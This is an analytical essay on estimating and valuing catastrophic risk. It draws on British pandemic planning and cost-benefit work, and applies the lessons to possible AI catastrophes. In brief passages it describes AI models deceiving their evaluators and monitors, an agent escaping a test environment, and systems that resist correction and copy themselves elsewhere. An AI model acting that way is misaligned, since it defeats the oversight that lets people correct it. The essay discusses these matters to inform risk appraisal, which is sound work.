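The count also varies by source. DHSC's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, the health department's plan, now lists six major pandemics since the start of the 20th century, which implies a probability of nearly 5% a year. The Department of Health's *Scientific Summary of Pandemic Influenza and its Mitigation* (2011) cites a proposed list of 13 influenza pandemics in 500 years, or 2.6% a year. Their fatality ratios ran from under 0.01% to over 2%, so knowing that a pandemic will happen tells us little about how many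 people will die.

The department's economists seem to have avoided the multiplication error. The *Minutes 16 May 2022* (2022) of SPI-M, the government's pandemic modelling advisers, describe how the department appraised influenza countermeasures. It modelled a repeat of 1918, a repeat of 2009, and two hybrids that combined the infectivity of one with the severity of the other. It used the reasonable worst case only to test how sensitive the results were. SPI-M also asked the department to try different probabilities of a pandemic. The error is therefore less likely in a full appraisal than in a short briefing to the ministers who decide what to fund.

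### Giving each severity its own probability

Insurers handle this problem with an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly chance of an event at least as bad as each possible severity. In the table above, the chance is about 4.1% for at least 30,000 deaths, 1.1% for at least 750,000 and 0.1% for at least 3 million. The expected loss is the area under the curve:

expected deaths per year = ∫ *r*(*s*) d*s*

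Here *r*(*s*) is the yearly chance of more than *s* deaths. For the three-step curve in the table, the area is the same 11,400.

*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) fitted a smooth curve of this kind to influenza pandemics worldwide, using the historical record since the 1700s and, for the most severe events, modelling from the insurance industry. One such model put the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1%. The fitted curve implies an average of 720,000 deaths a year and an annual loss of about $500 billion, or 0.6% of global income. Most of this comes from rare, severe pandemics.

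A longer record helps, but conditions change over its course. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected 395 epidemics of many diseases from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and treatments cut many later epidemics short. The spread of intensities, measured as deaths per year relative to world population, followed one stable pattern over the whole period, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. They therefore estimate that the recurrence time of an epidemic as intense as the one in 1918 was 91 years then and is 400 years now.

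Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 was should recur about every 59 years. Without lockdowns and other controls, COVID-19 might have killed eight times as many people, and they estimate that an epidemic that intense should recur about every 209 years. They also report a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a lifetime, but that figure is for the 209-year event. A reader could easily apply it to the pandemic that actually happened and so underestimate how often to expect another.

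The two curves give different probabilities for a pandemic as severe as 1918's. Marani and colleagues' estimated recurrence time of 400 years means a yearly chance of 0.25%, a quarter to a half of the insurance figure. Their 95% interval, 332 to 489 years, lies entirely above the 100 to 200 years that the insurance figure implies. The interval accounts for errors in the historical records but not for the choice of model, which matters more here.

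The two curves differ even more for the worst pandemics. At that extreme, doubling the severity makes an event about 2.5 times less likely on Fan and colleagues' curve, but only 1.6 times less likely on Marani and colleagues'. On Fan's curve, each doubling therefore adds a little less to the expected loss than the one before. On Marani's, each doubling adds more, so the total keeps growing until the curve reaches the whole human population, and an appraiser's estimate of the expected loss would depend mostly on where they cut the curve off. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that kills most people on Earth and got a recurrence time of under 12,000 years, although no epidemic in their data was remotely that severe.

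Nobody can fit such a curve to AI catastrophes, because there are no past cases to fit it to. But an appraiser can still require every probability to come with a stated severity, which rules out a surprising number of existing estimates.

### Inference from years without a catastrophe

One way to get a number is to treat the lack of any AI catastrophe so far as data. The usual tool is Laplace's rule of succession, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has happened in *s* of the past *n* years, the chance that it happens next year is:

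(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The rule follows from initially treating every yearly probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updating on the record. It is attractive because it never gives a probability of zero. For three pandemics in a century it gives 3.9%, not far from the officials' 3%. When no events have occurred, the estimate depends heavily on when the counting starts.

| Start of the count | Clean years by 2026 | Chance next year | Chance in the next ten years |
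|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop that named the field of AI, 1956 | 70 | 1/72, or 1.4% | 12% |
| AlphaGo beats a Go champion, 2016 | 10 | 1/12, or 8.3% | 48% |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 1/6, or 17% | 67% |

Each start date is defensible, but the resulting annual probabilities differ by a factor of 12. The shorter counts also contain very little evidence. The rule puts the chance at one in two before any years have passed, and a few years without a catastrophe only begin to lower it.

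The rule also assumes a constant hazard. No AI program in the 1970s could have caused a catastrophe, so a clean record from that decade is almost no evidence about current systems. The appraiser can drop the irrelevant years, but then has hardly any left. Even epidemics don't occur at a constant rate. Marani and colleagues put the recurrence time of a 1918-scale event at 400 years, but when they used the conventional method, which assumes a constant rate, they got 235. For AI, that assumption could easily lead the appraiser to underestimate the risk instead, because the systems are becoming more capable.

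A further problem is that extinction leaves no one to record it, so anyone who checks the history of their own species will find no extinctions, whether the yearly risk was 0.01% or 10%. Philosophers dispute how much this weakens the inference from a clean record to a low risk, because people are also more likely to be around to check if the risk was low. For survivable catastrophes, a clean record is ordinary evidence of low risk, but it is weak. A catastrophe with a 20% chance of happening each year would still be absent from about one decade in nine.

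Laplace's rule can still serve as a check against treating an event as impossible because it has no confirmed precedent. In 2019 British planners knew of no confirmed coronavirus pandemic and had no scenario for one. The rule would have put the yearly chance at about 1% if they counted a century without one, or about 5% if they counted only the years since the SARS outbreak. Both figures are crude, but either would have been much better than the zero the planners were in effect using. There may also have been a coronavirus pandemic shortly before that century. Hallett lists the cause of the "Russian flu" of 1889 to 1894, which killed about 132,000 people in Britain, as either influenza or a coronavirus.

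### Asking experts and forecasters

An appraiser can also ask people who study the hazard. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. Over three rounds of the Delphi method, the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revised their answers. For each risk in their area, they distributed probability across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years.

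The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments added no further safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%, followed by concentration of power at 18%. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the estimates for the top two fell to 12%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

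An appraiser who put these numbers into an expected-loss calculation would probably repeat the mistake with the 3%. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. At $10 million per statistical life, a million deaths is a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A chance of 21.5% over five years is about 4.7% a year, which implies an expected loss of about $5 billion a year if the typical catastrophe is a $100 billion cyberattack, and $470 billion if it is a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that different experts may have pictured different harms.

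An appraiser also cannot add the risks together. Eighteen risks at 10% or more would total at least 180%. An AI-assisted bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one catastrophe might set off another. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs, the figure a finance ministry would most want.

The format of the question may have inflated the answers. People who divide probability among a list of categories tend to spread it too evenly, and someone with no idea would put 20% in each of five levels, which is about the panel's highest figure. This is a reason to trust the experts' ranking more than their percentages, though it doesn't show that they were guessing, since they ranked the risks in a sensible order and gave reasons. The 95% interval on the top figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change with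 a different panel, not how accurate the experts are.

Forecasters have given estimates much lower than 21.5%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, the estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. But the tournament's catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, roughly 800 times as many as the one behind the 21.5% estimate. If AI disasters became rarer with severity at the same rate as Marani and colleagues' epidemics, a disaster 800 times as deadly would be about 115 times less likely. That would turn 21.5% into 0.19%, which is inside the tournament's range. Nobody knows whether AI disasters follow such a pattern, but two surveys can produce very different percentages and still be compatible if they define catastrophe differently.

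The disagreement within the tournament is harder to explain away because everyone answered the same question. The 0.35% came from AI specialists and the 0.01% from superforecasters, people with strong records on other forecasting questions. The specialists put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3% and the superforecasters at about 0.4%, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

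Neither group has clearly earned an appraiser's trust. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to become specialists in its dangers. Superforecasters built their records mostly on short-range questions, many of which had a base rate to start from. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. They gave odds of under 10% that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did.

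A department that commissions its own survey could avoid some of these problems by asking each expert for points on an exceedance curve: the yearly chance that AI causes more than 10,000 deaths, more than a million and more than 100 million. It would ask about financial losses separately. The answers would still be opinions, but the appraiser would know which loss to multiply each probability by.

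### Near misses and chains of events

Industries with few disasters often study near misses. The calculation is simple:

yearly chance of catastrophe = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

If there were four serious near misses a year and one in 200 would normally end in catastrophe, the yearly chance would be about 2%.

Counting near misses as well as past pandemics would have given officials reason to worry about coronaviruses before COVID-19. Almost all past pandemics were influenza, but Hallett lists four large outbreaks of dangerous disease in the early 21st century that stopped short of a pandemic, and coronaviruses caused three of them. An expert witness told the Inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. British officials used SARS only to set a worst case, when they should also have asked how often a similar virus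 would spread further.

An appraiser could now start a similar count for AI, since there were several serious incidents in 2026. The first number in the formula would still be unreliable, because it depends on how hard people look and what companies disclose. Hallett notes that closer surveillance for new infections produces more false alarms. Similarly, a company that monitors its models well will report more near misses than a careless one. The second number, the chance that an incident leads to catastrophe, is even harder to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a failed valve leads to a reactor accident because they know how the reactor works, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what would turn an AI agent's escape from a test environment into a lasting loss of control.

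Component models break that second number into smaller steps. In the pandemic modelling that *Global health 2050* describes, Madhav and colleagues separate the spark, usually a virus passing from an animal to a person, from the spread that follows. They then use historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible pandemics. Because sparks are far more common than pandemics, this method can use much more of the historical record.

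A component model of an AI-assisted biological attack might multiply the chance that a capable group tries in a given year, the chance that an AI model gives it decisive help, the chance that the attack then works, and the chance that health authorities fail to contain it. If these were 20%, 10%, 20% and 50%, the result would be 0.2% a year. If every step were twice as likely, the result would be 3.2%, so modest errors in the same direction can change the answer by a factor of 16.

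The steps may also fail together. Suppose a developer has two safeguards against loss of control and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both will fail 1% of the time. But a model that can deceive its evaluators can probably deceive its monitors too. If the second safeguard fails in half the cases where the first does, both will fail 5% of the time. A component model also covers only a route to catastrophe that someone has thought of, so its result is a minimum for the hazard as a whole.

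The main advantage of breaking the path to catastrophe into steps is that researchers can test some of them. In a RAND exercise, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams play hostile groups planning a biological attack, and found that access to a language model made little difference to their plans. This was useful evidence about one step, but it applied to the models of the time. An appraiser who used it in late 2026 would be assuming that nothing important had changed.

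### Asking underwriters to price a story

Insurers regularly price events that have never happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose applying insurers' skills to AI. They begin with what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They argue that for AI, analysts can't even list the possible events, let alone know their probabilities.

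Their template is an exercise in which the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program requires insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack. In the 2024 version, a car bomb with radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Insurers are told the quantity of explosive, the wind speed and which neighbourhoods the cloud reaches, and must report what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical bills.

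Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of AI disasters and a separate group of underwriters estimate how likely each is and how large a loss it would cause. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the cycle would repeat. In their simplest model, disasters arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size, so the expected loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss.

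Each round of the exercise identifies some disasters that no one had imagined, so they can at least be included in the total. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to be independent, presumably because people who invent a disaster are poor judges of whether it will happen. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) calls on the federal government to apply the terrorism exercise to the most severe AI risks.

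The idea is promising, but the terrorism exercise is a precedent only for estimating losses. Insurers assume that the bomb has gone off and estimate what they would lose, but not how likely the bomb is. They are well placed to do this because they know which buildings they cover near that corner and how many people work in them. They have no similar records of how often AI systems escape human control. *The possibilities and limits of insurance as governance in insuring pandemics* cites the economist Kunreuther, who held that a risk is insurable only if someone can identify it and set a premium for it. The risk of AI catastrophe is hard to identify and hard to price. Even the loss estimates would be incomplete, because insurers count only the claims they would have to pay, and human extinction would leave nobody to make a claim.

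Detailed stories can also distort judgement, because each added detail makes a story less probable but often more believable. The chance of a bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero, and the appraiser needs the chance of the whole class of attacks that the story represents. Carpenter and colleagues think detail can also restrain pessimism, since a vague fear may look implausible once someone has to spell out each step. Both effects seem real, and nobody has yet run the exercise on AI to see which is stronger. For now, an appraiser would do better to use underwriters' estimates for the size of the losses and get the probabilities elsewhere.

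### False precision and the implied zero

These methods are weak enough that one can reasonably argue for giving no probability at all. A figure such as 4.7% looks like a measurement, and readers soon forget how it was produced. Carpenter and colleagues concede that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering advised the British government not to set priorities mainly by likelihood, because likelihood is often hard to assess with confidence. Hallett agrees, and two former chief scientific advisers told the Inquiry that the focus on likelihood had been an error.

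That is good advice for deciding what to prepare for, but it isn't enough to decide how much to spend. If spending depended on severity alone, the worst disaster anyone could imagine would always come first, however far-fetched. An official who declines to estimate a probability in effect treats it as zero, because the appraisal will still produce a total, and a risk without a number adds nothing to it. This is roughly what happened with coronaviruses, when the health department's advisers could suggest no likelihood for anything worse than SARS and the department planned as though it were zero.

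The reply seems to me stronger than the objection, provided the appraiser gives a range and shows how it was derived. Nobody will mistake "between 0.1% and 3% a year for more than a million deaths, from two methods that disagree" for a measurement. The range may also be enough to make a decision, since some programmes will be worth their cost even at 0.1% and others won't be even at 3%. When the decision depends on where in the range the true probability lies, the appraiser can at least use break-even analysis to find the probability at which the programme becomes worth its cost.

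### Which errors would recur

Appraisals of AI catastrophe risk would almost certainly repeat the mismatch between probability and severity, and the errors would be larger. In the pandemic case, pairing a 3% probability with 750,000 deaths roughly doubled the expected loss. Published definitions of an AI catastrophe range from $100 billion of damage to 5 billion deaths, so pairing the probability of one with the severity of another could make the expected loss wrong by a factor of thousands.

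Officials are also likely to implicitly treat the probability of an AI catastrophe as zero, as they did with coronaviruses. They would have an easier excuse this time, because experts disagree so openly about it.

Treating the influenza hazard as constant did limited harm because the rate of new pandemics changes only over decades. AI systems change within months, so a survey or safety test can be out of date before the department finishes its appraisal.

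In 2019, officials could call their confidence high because they had a century of pandemics to cite, even though only one was severe. AI has no comparable record, so of the errors in pandemic appraisal, high confidence in a thin record is the least likely to recur in the same form. The closest danger is that a minister sees a narrow interval around an expert survey's estimate and treats it as the same kind of evidence as a historical record.

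## Valuing losses that may be permanent

Once an appraiser has a scenario and a probability, they estimate the size of the loss. Before COVID-19, British planners tended to count pandemic losses too narrowly. One well-documented example is the decision about whether to stockpile eye protection for health and care workers.

### The eye-protection decision

In late 2015 the Department of Health asked NERVTAG, its advisory group on new respiratory viruses, what protective equipment the country should hold for an influenza pandemic. In 2016 the group recommended eye protection for all hospital, ambulance, community and social care staff in close contact with patients (NERVTAG, 2025). It had some evidence that the virus could enter through the eye, but described the evidence for its advice on masks as "thin".

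At a meeting in June 2017, a health official objected to "the very large incremental cost of adding in eye protection", according to minutes quoted in The Independent. The department expected the cost of the stockpile's protective equipment to rise four- to six-fold. The advisers met again after "analytical advice that this would not be cost-effective", according to minutes of the Department of Health's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Programme Board* (2023). By September they had changed their advice to say that staff did not need eye protection for routine use, only for situations such as those where body fluids were likely to reach the face.

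It is odd that a cost analysis changed the clinical advice. Nguyen-Van-Tam (2023), in *First Written Statement of Professor Sir Jonathan Nguyen-Van-Tam*, says that as chair he kept NERVTAG out of policy and commercial matters. In a 2015 discussion of antiviral drugs, the group had treated cost-effectiveness as outside its scope. If the department had left the recommendation alone and declined to pay for it, ministers would have known that they were accepting a risk. Instead, the experts revised their advice, which made the smaller stockpile look like all the staff needed.

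The board's minutes give the analysts' conclusion but not their calculation, so they don't show which benefits the analysts counted. The department has since explained the assumptions behind the whole stockpile in a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Planners estimated how many of each item staff would use per contact with a patient who had influenza symptoms. They made no allowance for infected people without symptoms, for staff who might need protection with every patient, or for a breakdown in normal supply. Hallett (2026) adds in *Module 5 Report* that the planners intended the stockpile only for hospitals and expected care homes and GP surgeries to buy their own equipment.

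An analysis on those assumptions would leave out much of the benefit of eye protection, including preventing staff from passing on infections in care homes. It would also ignore the money saved by not having to buy equipment in an emergency. NHS trusts ordered £146 million of protective equipment in 2019, according to the National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). Hallett puts pandemic spending on protective equipment by the UK's four governments at about £14.9 billion, and finds that they wasted almost £10 billion of this. If a better stockpile had prevented a tenth of the waste, it would have saved about £1 billion. With a 4% chance of a pandemic each year, that saving alone would have been worth about £40 million a year.

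Planners had also preferred just-in-time contracts, under which suppliers promised to deliver equipment when a pandemic began, because a larger stockpile would have cost more to store. But in a pandemic every country wants the same goods at once. One French supplier could not deliver its respirators because the French government had requisitioned them. The contracts looked cheap largely because planners had not accounted for the chance that suppliers would fail to deliver when Britain needed the equipment.

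None of this proves that the 2017 decision was wrong. Britain kept buying some eye protection, and Contracts Finder (2017) lists a four-year contract for safety glasses starting in April 2017. Hallett reports that Welsh stocks of eye protectors lasted ten weeks, longer than the gloves or aprons, although Northern Ireland had none by March 2020. Stockpiled goggles that the department had bought in 2009 and issued in large numbers during the pandemic also failed splash tests, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). An appraiser who assumed that those goggles worked would have seen little benefit in buying better ones.

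The result of an appraisal like this can easily depend on which losses the analyst counts. Suppose eye protection cost £10 million a year and the chance of the worst-case pandemic was 1% a year. The purchase would break even if it reduced the harm from that pandemic by £1 billion, which is 0.05% of the £2 trillion at which officials valued the whole worst case. But if the analysts counted only illness among staff, and valued that at £5 billion, eye protection would have to prevent a fifth of it to break even.

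### What COVID-19 cost

Economists have long argued that the welfare loss from a disease includes the cost of avoiding it as well as the illness itself (Philipson, Fendrick and colleagues, 2025, *The Value of Medical Innovation in the Fight Against COVID-19*). In October 2020, Cutler and Summers estimated both for the United States in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*. Their total was 90% of a year's GDP, or nearly $200,000 for a family of four. Eighteen months later, the Institute for Progress repeated the exercise with better data in *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022).

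| Loss, in trillions of dollars | Cutler and Summers, 2020 | Institute for Progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | 7.6 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Deaths | 4.4 | 3.3 to 6.5 |
| Long-term illness | 2.6 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Mental health | 1.6 | 2.3 to 6.3 |
| Lost education | not counted | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Cost of relief programmes | not counted | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Total | 16.1 | about 10 to 22 |

The two totals agree partly by luck. Cutler and Summers took lost output from a July 2020 Congressional Budget Office projection, and the economy then recovered much faster than projected. But they assumed 625,000 deaths, while the Institute for Progress expected at least 1.1 million.

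Even estimates of lost output differ widely. The USC Schaeffer Center's *COVID-19's total cost to the economy in US will reach $14 trillion* gives a figure at least five times the institute's for a similar period. The institute measured how far output fell below the economy's estimated potential, while the Schaeffer researchers compared output with their own projection of an economy without the pandemic. The value placed on the deaths depends just as heavily on method. At $10 million per statistical life, 1.1 to 1.4 million deaths would come to $11 trillion to $14 trillion. The institute instead counted lost years of healthy life and got less than half as much, because most of the dead were old.

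Deaths make up only about 30% of the total in either estimate, so an appraiser who counts only lives will miss most of the loss from a pandemic like COVID-19. But a large total does not make every measure worthwhile, because a measure's benefit is only the part of the loss it would prevent. Goggles, for example, could not have prevented the whole $16 trillion loss, however many were bought. Cutler and Summers estimated this benefit for mass testing and contact tracing, and found that it would be about 30 times the cost, counting only the deaths and severe illness avoided.

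### When nobody can rebuild

The estimate of lost American output fell by more than two-thirds between 2020 and 2022 because businesses reopened and people went back to work. Analysts estimating pandemic losses usually assume some recovery of this kind, and that survivors will learn something from which another generation will benefit. Human extinction would rule all of that out. The loss would include everything that people now alive would have done, and the lives of all future generations.

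A permanent loss of human control is harder to value, because people might survive it. Suppose AI systems took over the economy and the government, output kept rising, nobody died, and people could never take back control. An appraiser who counted only changes in output and deaths would record a gain. Most people would surely pay something to avoid such a future, but the appraiser can't infer how much from wages or house prices. For now the appraiser can only describe this loss in words and report it beside the total, which the Green Book allows for large effects that officials can't express in money.

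Discounting also removes much of the difference in value between a permanent loss and a very long one. The table below compares a constant annual loss that never ends with one that stops after 40 years, roughly the remaining life of an average American adult.

| Discount rate | Value of the permanent loss, relative to the 40-year loss |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.2 times |
| 3% | 1.4 times |
| 3.5% | 1.3 times |
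| 7% | 1.1 times |

At Britain's new headline discount rate of 3%, counting the years after the first 40 raises the present value of a constant yearly loss by less than half. At 7%, those years add very little. They add more if the yearly loss grows with the economy. With growth of 2% and a discount rate of 3%, the present value of a permanent loss is about three times that of a 40-year loss. If growth matches or exceeds the discount rate, the total has no limit. That could matter for AI, since some economists expect it to speed up growth considerably.

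Many philosophers see no good reason to give people less weight because they will be born later. The economist Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928. But the problem with giving every future generation full weight is that there might be trillions of future people, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify almost any sacrifice today.

### Leaving future generations out

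Shulman and Thornley avoid this problem by using ordinary cost-benefit analysis and counting only people alive now. They are responding to longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Many longtermists argue that we should prevent catastrophes because it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley object that many voters reject this premise, and that a government that acted on it would impose extreme burdens on its own citizens.

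Their figure of a 1% risk of death per decade starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe by their definition would kill at least 5 billion of up to 9 billion people, so each person's risk of dying is about five-ninths of 1.85%. At $10 million per statistical life, removing that risk would be worth about $100,000 to each American. A programme that cut it by a hundredth would be worth $1,000 each, or about $340 billion across the country.

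More than half of the 17% comes from AI, the most speculative of the three estimates. Without AI, the risk of death would still be about 0.45% per decade. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more to prevent catastrophes in general therefore holds even under considerable scepticism about AI, but their case for spending on AI safety does not. Ord's estimate for AI also covers any outcome that permanently destroys humanity's potential, including some in which most people live on under AI control. Shulman and Thornley treat all these outcomes as if they killed at least 5 billion people.

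Marginal cost also matters, because a large total risk does not show that the next dollar will reduce it. Governments would presumably start with the cheapest measures, and each further reduction would cost more than the last. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the United States should pay up to $34 billion for each 0.001-percentage-point cut in everyone's risk of death, and stop when the price exceeds that. Someone who cared a lot about future generations would keep spending. Shulman and Thornley say that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. That is true only if the price rises so steeply that little risk reduction is left to buy beyond the stopping point, and nobody has measured this for AI. Their more modest claim, that governments should spend more than they do now, is safer, because governments have not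 yet paid for many of the cheap measures.

### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) addresses the question in its title both with and without counting future generations. The published abstract concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of the scenarios considered. The more detailed results below come from the March 2025 draft.

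In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which strikes or doesn't at the end of a period of about ten years. They should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much in lost enjoyment as it gains them in expected future life. Jones rearranges this condition into a formula:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, and *δ* is the risk itself. The term *η* is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, *v*, is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption a year, *v* is about 180. Jones takes 1% for the risk and 0.01 for effectiveness, which he considers cautious:

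0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

This suggests spending about 1.8% of GDP. Two of the inputs have some basis in surveys or government practice, but the 0.01 is a guess.

In the full model, spending becomes less effective as it rises. The baseline assumes a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most half, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. With a starting risk of 0.5%, optimal spending is 8.3%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, it rises to 29.5%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs and got an average of 8.1%.

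In a third of those simulations the best choice was to spend nothing. This happens, approximately, when

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

where *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years, and *W* is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls below one if the spending is a fifth as effective, or if the extinction risk is 0.1%. The superforecasters' estimate of about 0.4% by 2100 is roughly 0.05% per decade, so anyone who trusts them and accepts Jones's other inputs should conclude that the money is better spent elsewhere.

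The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the draft's own numbers. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending at that rate for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. The spending would lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, or a quarter of what each person would pay. The draft's calculation appears to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one. Including all ten years of lost consumption lowers the product in the baseline from 3 to 0.3, and the best choice is then to spend nothing.

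The simulations use the same set-up, so their 8.1% average is probably also too high. The simple formula's estimate is more credible. Its 1.8% of GDP, spread over ten years, is about 0.18% a year, or roughly $50 billion for the United States. That is still far more than governments now spend on AI safety, but it depends entirely on the guess about effectiveness. Anyone citing the 1% of GDP in the published abstract should first repeat this check on the final chapter.

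### COVID-19 as a benchmark

Jones also makes a comparison with the pandemic that doesn't require a model. The United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so a similar effort might be worthwhile.

The 4% was output lost during an emergency, when people could see the danger and knew that staying at home would help. It is little evidence of what people will pay to prevent a disaster they can't yet see, and the record of pandemic preparedness suggests that they will pay very little. Jones says there is "little sense" that 4% was the right amount. An earlier paper he wrote with two colleagues, based on early estimates of the death rate, found that it would be worth giving up 28% of GDP to avoid the deaths.

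The 0.3% is also the wrong risk to set against the 4%, because it reflects the deaths that happened despite the response rather than those it prevented. Atkeson and Kissler (2024) estimate that changes in behaviour and vaccination together saved close to 800,000 American lives over four years, about 0.24% of the population. At $10 million each, those lives were worth $8 trillion, about ten times the lost output. This comparison overstates the value of the response, because vaccines account for some of the lives saved, the response did other harm such as lost schooling, and many of the people it saved were old. An AI appraisal has no equivalent estimate, because nobody knows how many lives any given measure would save.

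### Applying the value of a statistical life to everyone at once

Governments derive the value of a statistical life from choices about small risks that fall on separate people. If someone will pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, scaling up in proportion implies that they should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 million to avoid certain death. Most people earn less than $100,000 in a year, and hardly anyone has $10 million. For all Americans together, the total would be about $3,400 trillion, or nearly 120 years of GDP. No country could pay that, so the total can't measure what people would pay.

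Willingness to pay must therefore grow more slowly than the risk once the sums become large. Jones allows for this by assuming that each extra dollar people give up hurts them more than the last. Most appraisals can avoid the problem because a real programme changes the risk only slightly. If it lowered everyone's chance of death by 0.001 percentage points, the usual value would be a reasonable guide, because each person would be paying for a small reduction. An appraiser should price that change rather than the whole catastrophe.

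Even then the figure may be too low. People who accept a higher wage for dangerous work expect their families and towns to outlive them, which would not happen if everyone died together. Many people would presumably pay extra for their children to survive, or for the things they care about to continue after they die, but data on wages and road safety measure almost none of this extra value.

### The dismal theorem

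The economist Martin Weitzman reached a more extreme conclusion in a 2009 paper about climate change. He showed that when people have too little data to rule out very large losses, the expected benefit of protecting themselves can be infinite. He called this the dismal theorem.

Whether the expected value of a dollar saved for the disaster is finite depends on whether the probability of worse outcomes falls faster than the value of a dollar rises. Suppose, as in Jones's model, that an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to people each time their consumption halves. If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, it adds twice as much to the expected value, and the total grows without limit. If each is a tenth as likely, it adds only 40% as much, and the total is finite. With few observations, nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth.

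William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One is that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. If it did, people would give up nearly everything to avoid a tiny chance of an asteroid strike, and they don't. Robert Pindyck showed that the infinite result disappears if the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling. Weitzman accepted that some limit was necessary and suggested something like a value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole, but warned that the answer would depend heavily on where analysts set the limit.

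The critics seem right about the infinity, and an appraiser couldn't use it anyway. If protection against AI, asteroids and pandemics all had infinite value, there would be no way to divide a budget among them. Weitzman's warning about the limit is more useful, and it applies to AI at least as well as to climate change, because there is even less data on AI. When a result depends mainly on how bad the appraiser assumes the worst case to be, the appraisal should give results for two or three assumptions.

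### If accidents recur and people survive them

These models mostly concern a single disaster from which recovery may be impossible. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) instead expects AI accidents, misuse and disruption to keep happening. The paper builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with tightly linked parts will inevitably fail from time to time. Jackson argues that countries should compete for the largest net benefit over the long run. A country that handles the accidents well could overtake the one that first built the most advanced systems.

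Jackson explores four intermediate scenarios with different levels of cost from AI risk, and finds that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound. For example, if accidents cut annual growth by one percentage point in an unprepared country and half a point in a prepared one, the prepared country will be about 10% richer after 20 years. In these scenarios, an appraiser could use much the same methods as for floods or cyber attacks. Accidents would provide data, and measures that limit the damage would have large benefits.

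Whether AI losses are recoverable depends on whether people can still correct a system after it has failed. Perrow studied industries such as nuclear power, where an accident can be terrible but the technology does not resist repair. The case for unrecoverable loss rests on AI systems that would resist correction and could copy themselves elsewhere. Nobody has seen such a loss, so the case relies on reasoning and on tests of existing models. Jackson's account fits experience with other technologies better, but that experience is weak evidence about AI because those technologies cannot resist correction and AI might.

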